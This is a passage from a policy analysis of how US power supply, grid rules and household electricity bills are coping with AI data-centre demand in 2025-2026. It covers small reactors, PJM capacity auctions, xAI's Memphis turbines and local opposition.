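Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy and Aalo Atomics each brought a test reactor to criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, by Trump's deadline of 4 July 2026. His goal was three reactors. Aalo says it took eight months from breaking ground to a chain reaction, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The department describes the Antares reactor as the first new privately developed American design in over 40 years to reach criticality without using ordinary water as its coolant.

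That is an achievement, and it suggests that the department's authorisation process can move quickly. But the Antares and Aalo tests were at "zero power", meaning the reactors produced almost no heat. Such a test confirms that the fuel and controls behave as the designers calculated. It does not show that the reactor can run hot for years, generate electricity or do so at a price anyone will pay. To sell power commercially, a company also normally needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the department's test approval does not replace. Acharya and Tamborrino's *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (2026) therefore calls what follows "the hard part".

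The department expects later reactors to produce electricity from 2027. The first ones will be small, and a supply large enough to matter to the grid looks unlikely before the 2030s. Their cost is uncertain because no company has built them in quantity, but it could be high. The start-up NuScale and its customers cancelled a planned 462 MW plant in Idaho in 2023, when its estimated cost was $9.3 billion, or about $20 billion per gigawatt.

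New large reactors use proven designs but take much longer to build. The administration plans to lend $17.5 billion to support ten of them, according to *Nuclear developers hit Trump's July 4 deadline* (Patteson, 2026). The loans are for parts that take years to make, and would cover only a small part of the cost of ten reactors. The last two completed in the US, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion together and opened seven years late. Taylor and Reolfi found 2.2 GW of nuclear capacity due in 2032 in the EIA's data, equivalent to about two large reactors. That date is probably optimistic, given the delays at Vogtle.

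### Transmission: support for some lines and not others

New transmission lines connect remote plants to cities and let regions share power. The Trump White House called for a larger grid in its AI Action Plan, but its record on individual projects is mixed.

On 23 July 2025, the day the plan came out, the Energy Department cancelled a conditional $4.9 billion loan guarantee for the Grain Belt Express. The proposed transmission line would run about 800 miles from Kansas to Indiana and carry up to 5 GW. The department said that the developer, Invenergy, was unlikely to meet the conditions and that the project did not need federal help. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had pressed for the cancellation on behalf of farmers who did not want the line on their land. Invenergy said it would continue with private money. The line was to carry a lot of wind power, but Invenergy had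 also offered to connect gas plants, which gave a government that favoured gas a reason to support it.

In October 2025 the department guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan to the utility AEP to rebuild about 5,000 miles of existing lines in five states. Rebuilding is faster than starting a new route because the company already has the land. Better wires can also carry much more power. But rebuilding does less than new routes to connect regions that have few lines between them.

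The largest recent project is SunZia, a transmission line of about 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona. It serves a 3.65 GW wind farm that the EIA expected to begin commercial operation in 2026. The developers first proposed the line in 2006, and the federal government gave its main approval in 2023, under Biden. Those 17 years support the administration's complaint that permits take too long, but they also show that a president can build little within one term unless the approvals are already in place.

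### Carbon emissions from the new gas plants

The main climate objection is that gas plants built for AI will emit carbon dioxide for decades. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. If developers build the 66 GW that the EIA forecasts and run it at 60% of capacity, the plants would generate about 350 TWh a year and emit about 140 million tonnes, roughly a tenth of current emissions from US power generation.

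On the same assumptions, the 16.9 GW under construction for data centres would emit about 35 million tonnes a year. All 378 GW in development would emit nearly 800 million tonnes a year, though few expect developers to build it all. These estimates exclude methane leaks from wells and pipelines. They may also be too low for on-site plants, because the engines that developers buy to avoid the turbine queue tend to emit more, as Chacko notes in *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled* (2026).

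Supporters reply that gas displaces coal, which emits more than twice as much carbon dioxide for the same electricity. If all 350 TWh replaced coal power, emissions would fall by about 200 million tonnes a year. American power stations cut much of their pollution in the 2010s by switching from coal to gas, when total demand was flat. Gas is less likely to replace coal when demand is growing, because the country can use the new gas plants and keep the old coal plants too.

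So far there is little sign that gas is displacing coal. Power companies retired less than 1 GW of coal capacity in 2025, the least since 2009, according to Taylor and Reolfi. Coal generation rose that year while gas generation fell, as Gearino reported in *Texas Seizes the Solar Crown From California* (2026). Coal closures have since picked up, and a further 3.6 GW is due to close in the year to September 2027. But the administration can't easily argue that gas will displace coal while it orders coal plants to stay open.

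The reactor dates above make it hard to accept another reply, that the gas plants being built now are a bridge to nuclear power. A gas plant that opens in 2029 could run until the 2060s, and its owner will have little reason to close it early after paying to build it. The bridge argument would be stronger if the government required new gas plants to close or capture their carbon by a fixed date, but the administration has proposed removing all carbon dioxide limits on them.

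AI companies also point to their purchases of carbon-free power. These purchases can lead to wind, solar and nuclear plants that would not otherwise be built. But a company can buy solar power in one state while its data centre burns gas in another, and the purchase does not help people who live near the gas plant.

### xAI's turbines around Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. It is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood with a long history of industrial pollution. The local utility could not supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. It did not get air permits for them, relying on an exemption for temporary equipment.

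In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines from the air, with about 420 MW of combined capacity. It estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. In July the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines that limited their nitrogen oxide emissions to 87 tons a year. The limit is far below the estimate partly because the permit covers fewer turbines and partly because it required pollution controls.

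Air measurements have not settled how much harm the turbines did. Tests for the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but did not cover ozone, the main component of smog. University of Tennessee researchers found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen by 79% since xAI arrived. The turbines may not account for the whole increase, because peaks vary with the weather and other large polluters operate nearby.

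The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice in June 2025 that it intended to sue xAI. The dispute then spread to Southaven, just across the Mississippi border, where xAI installed more turbines for a second data centre. In January 2026 the EPA rejected the argument that turbines are exempt from permit rules if they are portable. In April the NAACP sued xAI over the Southaven site. The company says it has followed the law and that its permanent turbines have advanced pollution controls.

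The cost of delay helps explain why xAI did not wait. Colossus opened with about 100,000 chips, the same number as in Newkirk and colleagues' model, in which each month of delay costs about $175 million in lost computing. A company facing such losses has a strong reason to start its turbines first and argue about permits later. Faster permits would weaken that incentive, which supports the administration's case, but only if regulators also enforce the limits.

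## Grid connections, household bills and local opposition

For most of 2025 the administration concentrated on electricity supply. From October the debate was about how data centres should connect to the grid and who should pay for the power plants and lines they need. Federal officials have some control over connections but much less over how costs reach household bills.

### Faster connections and the limits of federal power

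In October 2025 Energy Secretary Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads, meaning very big electricity customers such as data centres. His proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's newsletter. FERC responded on 18 June 2026 with an order to each of the six regional grid operators it regulates, telling them that their rules for large loads appeared unfair or unclear. The operators had 60 days to defend the rules or propose changes, and could ask for a delay of up to 90 days.

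FERC claimed exclusive authority over interstate transmission service for large loads, including the studies that determine which grid upgrades a new customer needs. It left the states to regulate the terms on which a data centre buys power, which companies may sell it, and where developers may build. FERC can decide what PJM charges a utility, but a state regulator decides how much of that charge the utility passes on to households. Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC had not dealt with who pays for grid upgrades in PJM, as Howland reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

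PJM had its own plan to connect large loads that did not bring matching new generation, but to cut their power first in a shortage. On 9 October FERC rejected most of this plan because it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). So Congress's decision to leave much of the electricity system to the states has been an obstacle to both the administration's push for speed and its emergency orders for coal plants.

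The grid operators answered the June orders on 16 November, about when the full extension would have run out. PJM proposed to study new power plants and new large loads together in a one-year review, while others focused on flexible demand and clearer costs, as Howland reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). FERC commissioner David LaCerte had warned in June that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them.

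### How a data centre raises other people's bills

The largest measured effect in PJM comes through its capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available in a future year. All winning plants receive the same price, set where supply meets PJM's forecast demand. Extra demand can therefore raise the price of all capacity, including what existing customers would have needed anyway.

Data centres can pay for all their own capacity and still raise other customers' bills by far more than they pay. In a hypothetical region that needs 100,000 MW of capacity at $100 per MW-day (the price of having one megawatt available for one day), the yearly cost is $3.65 billion. If new data centres add 2,000 MW of demand and the price rises to $150, they pay about $110 million a year, while everyone else's combined bill rises by more than $1.8 billion.

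In the auction whose results PJM (2026) announced on 14 July, it bought 138,318 MW at $325 per MW-day for the year from June 2028:

**138,318 MW × $325 × 365 days ≈ $16.4 billion**

Not all customers will pay that price, because some utilities own plants or have long-term contracts. The price was the highest allowed under a cap that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had won after a legal dispute with PJM. Without the cap, the auction would have cleared at $554.72, according to Techstrong.it, and the same capacity would have cost about $28 billion.

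Even at the capped price, PJM fell 6,831 MW short of the capacity it needs to meet its reliability standard. The shortfall leaves smaller reserves, though it does not make blackouts certain. Only 525 MW of the capacity PJM bought came from new plants and upgrades to old ones. High prices are supposed to attract new plants, and the price rose from $28.92 for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26 and has been at least $325 in every auction since. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) attributes the weak response to uncertainty about how many data centres will open and to PJM's plans to change the market. The cap may also discourage investors. Until new plants open, customers are mostly paying more for existing plants.

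Data centres can also raise other customers' bills through the shared cost of the grid. When a utility strengthens its network for a data centre, it may spread part of the cost across all its customers. A large customer with its own power plant can also reduce its share by subtracting the plant's output from its demand, even though it still relies on the grid if the plant fails. PJM used to allow this without limit. FERC has since accepted a 50 MW threshold, according to the National Law Review, partly because of the risk of shifting costs to others.

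### How much of the increase is due to data centres

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much data centres add to the cost of each auction by recalculating the result without them in the demand forecast. Its estimate for the July auction was $6.3 billion, or 38% of the total cost. For the last four auctions combined, it was $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, according to BTW Media.

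Much of this is for data centres that have not been built yet. Utility Dive reported that the monitor attributed $6.5 billion in the December 2025 auction to data centres, including about $6.2 billion to those still to be built. If developers cancel some of those projects, other customers will have paid higher prices for demand that never arrived.

Data centres have a noticeable but not enormous effect on current bills. In the first seven months of 2026, they added $10.48 per MWh to PJM's wholesale cost of power through the capacity market, or 9% of the total, according to Utility Dive (2026). A household using 900 kWh a month would pay about $9 more a month if its utility passed on the full amount. This excludes any effect on transmission costs or on the price of the electricity itself. The July auction's price is 2.5% below the previous one, so it won't add much to bills, but it will keep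 them high.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, blame PJM instead. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres. They reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and concluded that the model undercounts the capacity of existing plants by about 3.8 GW. In their view, PJM gives too little credit for the extra power gas turbines produce in cold air, and for how much more resistant plants have become to winter weather since a severe storm in 2022. They estimate that correcting this would have saved $6.7 billion in the auction for 2025/26 and $4.9 billion in the next. They also criticise PJM for paying old and new plants the same price, and for offering one-year contracts that start too soon for anyone to build a plant.

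The sharp fall in plant breakdowns last winter gives some support to their claim about winter performance. Their explanation is compatible with the one based on rising demand, because when supply is this tight, a few gigawatts of extra demand or of uncounted supply can each move the price a long way. Both estimates can be right, but adding them together would count some of the same dollars twice. The market's design determines how much a given amount of new demand costs everyone else, but data centres are still the main source of that demand.

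There is also evidence that growth in demand can lower bills. Much of what utilities charge pays for wires and plants that cost the same however much power people use, so higher sales spread those costs more widely. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Berkeley Lab found in 2025 that retail prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024. That period ended before PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. Growth probably helps customers while the grid has spare capacity but hurts them once it runs short, as it has in PJM.

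### The emergency purchase

In January 2026 the National Energy Dominance Council and the governors of all 13 PJM states agreed on principles for dealing with the shortage. PJM then planned a one-time purchase of about 6,800 MW of new capacity under contracts of up to 15 years, and planned to charge the cost to the large loads responsible for the shortage. The longer contracts address one of SemiAnalysis's complaints, since a developer can borrow against 15 years of income much more easily than against one year.

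They also make mistakes expensive. PJM would pay an average of up to $555 per MW-day. At that price, 6,831 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or nearly $21 billion over 15 years, whether or not the data centres opened. Boswall and colleagues point out that no data-centre company had committed to pay. PJM would charge the utilities and other suppliers that buy power for customers, and each state would then need rules to pass the charge on to data centres. By August no state had adopted such rules, so households could end up paying.

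FERC accepted most of PJM's plan on 29 September but suspended it for five months, largely over how to divide the costs. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess", according to *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026). PJM's revised plan of 29 October (PJM, 2026) would base each area's share of the costs on the growth of large loads between summer 2026 and the year starting June 2028. Bidding would open on 1 March 2027, with results on 10 May.

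The delay may have saved customers a lot of money. Utilities cut their forecasts of large loads in the meantime, and analysts at the bank Jefferies now think PJM may need to buy as little as 630 MW, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). At the maximum price, that would cost under $2 billion over 15 years. The shortfall could shrink by more than 90% without a collapse in demand because it is the small difference between two very large numbers. Cutting the forecast by about 6 GW, some 4% of the capacity PJM needs, removes most of it.

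The same revision raises doubts about the July auction, where PJM used the older forecast. In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to postpone its next auction, planned for December, until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They warned of billions in unnecessary costs (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026). The monitor wants new data centres to bring their own generation or have PJM buy it for them separately, through 15-year contracts. Either option would stop their demand from raising the price for everyone else. Other American power markets already require large new customers to sign supply contracts that cover the cost of new plants, according to the credit-rating agency Moody's (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

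### Using less power at peak times

A cheaper option is for data centres to draw less power from the grid when it is under most strain. Planners build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so a customer that can cut back during those hours needs much less new capacity. A data centre could shift work to another site, pause the training of a model, or run on batteries or backup generators.

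Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that American grids could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption. They compared demand with existing peaks and did not model limits on local transmission lines, so the practical figure is probably lower. For the 100,000-chip site that Newkirk and colleagues modelled, losing 0.25% of a year's computing would cost about $5 million, while waiting another month for a connection would cost about $175 million. A company building such a site should accept some interruptions if doing so lets it open even a few weeks earlier.

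Regulators have begun to offer this bargain. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to create an interruptible service that lets data centres beside power plants connect before grid upgrades are finished, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. In June 2026 it approved a conditional service for large loads in the Southwest Power Pool. The October ruling against PJM therefore does not rule out flexible demand, though it leaves states much of the power to impose it. The main drawback is that diesel backup generators would add to local pollution on days when demand is already high.

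### The pledge and the "mandate"

On 4 March 2026 seven technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They made five commitments:

- to "build, bring or buy" the new power their data centres need;
- to pay for the grid infrastructure that serves them;
- to negotiate separate electricity rates with utilities and states;
- to hire and train local workers;
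- to make backup generators available to the grid in shortages, where possible.

The pledge is voluntary and does not bind developers who did not sign it. The separate rates also need the agreement of state regulators, who did not sign either. A data centre can also open before the plant meant to supply it. One that opens in 2027 and buys power from a plant due in 2030 will compete for existing capacity for three years, raising the price for everyone even if it pays all its own bills.

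Little public evidence shows whether the companies are complying. PJM's auction four months after they signed attracted almost no new capacity, but few plants could have been planned in that time, so it is a poor test. In October the Energy Department urged better tracking of whether projects are delayed, reduced or cancelled, so that the customers responsible for new plants can be charged for them, according to Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026). Without such records it will be hard to tell whether the companies have kept their pledge.

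Trump went further on 21 October, posting that large new data centres "are mandated by me to make their own electricity" and should give or sell any surplus to the community or the grid. He also urged companies to pay a "dividend" to the places that host them. He gave no amount, eligibility rules or timetable, and the pledge lets companies buy power instead of generating it, as EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026) pointed out.

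The post has no legal force, and even an executive order could not bind the companies. Trump could require self-supply on federal land, where the government can set conditions for builders, as it did under Biden's order. Congress could also act. The main Republican proposal, Senator Jon Husted's Ratepayer Protection Act, would only have told state regulators to consider making technology companies pay, and Senate Democrats blocked it, according to *Trump's Desperate Data Center Pivot* (2026), from the left-leaning outlet Talking Points Memo.

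Companies might still pay dividends without a law. Almazora (2026) reported in *Trump urges data centers to pay communities a ‘dividend’ for support* that an executive at Nebius, which builds AI data centres, told CNBC the idea was "not crazy". But a dividend would go to the people near a data centre, while higher capacity prices are spread across a region of 67 million people. The dividend could make a project more popular locally without helping most of the people whose bills the project raises.

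### Local opposition and the midterms

Public opinion turned against data centres quickly in 2026. Pew Research Center asked Americans in January, and again in July and August, whether data centres were mostly good or mostly bad in several respects.

| Effect on | Mostly bad, January | Mostly bad, July–August |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% |

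In the later survey, only 4% in each case thought the effect was mostly good. Views of the economic effects were more favourable. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas* found that in January 25% thought data centres were mostly good for local jobs and 15% thought they were mostly bad. Opinion on local tax revenue was similar.

Most Americans oppose new data centres in their area. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 61% opposed, up from 49% four months earlier, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Opposition was highest among adults under 30, at 70%. In May, Gallup found 71% opposed, a higher share than it has ever recorded for nuclear power plants. According to Pluribus News, Gallup's respondents most often cited water use and energy consumption, each at 18%, followed by higher utility bills at 15%. People at local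 hearings also often complain about noise from cooling equipment and the loss of farmland.

These answers measure what people believe about bills, which may differ from the actual effect of data centres. There is less evidence of harm outside PJM. But the opposition matters whether or not it is well informed, because state and local governments decide where data centres go. Federal permitting reform could not have prevented the Texas governor's halt to new data centres, for example.

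Trump at first dismissed the opponents. In August he said communities would refuse data centres only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor", and urged them to "let Data Reign", according to ABC11's *'Let Data Reign'* (2026). Other Republicans were already moving away from that position. Vice President JD Vance and Senate majority leader John Thune suggested that data centres should supply their own power, and Thune added that companies should not build where local people did not want them. Trump's October post came less than two weeks before the midterm elections.

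Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) that candidates of both parties had campaigned on electricity bills blamed on data centres. The issue may not have changed many votes. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI decided few contests beyond some local races and ballot measures. But it considered strong federal AI legislation much more likely than before, although Trump would still have to sign it.
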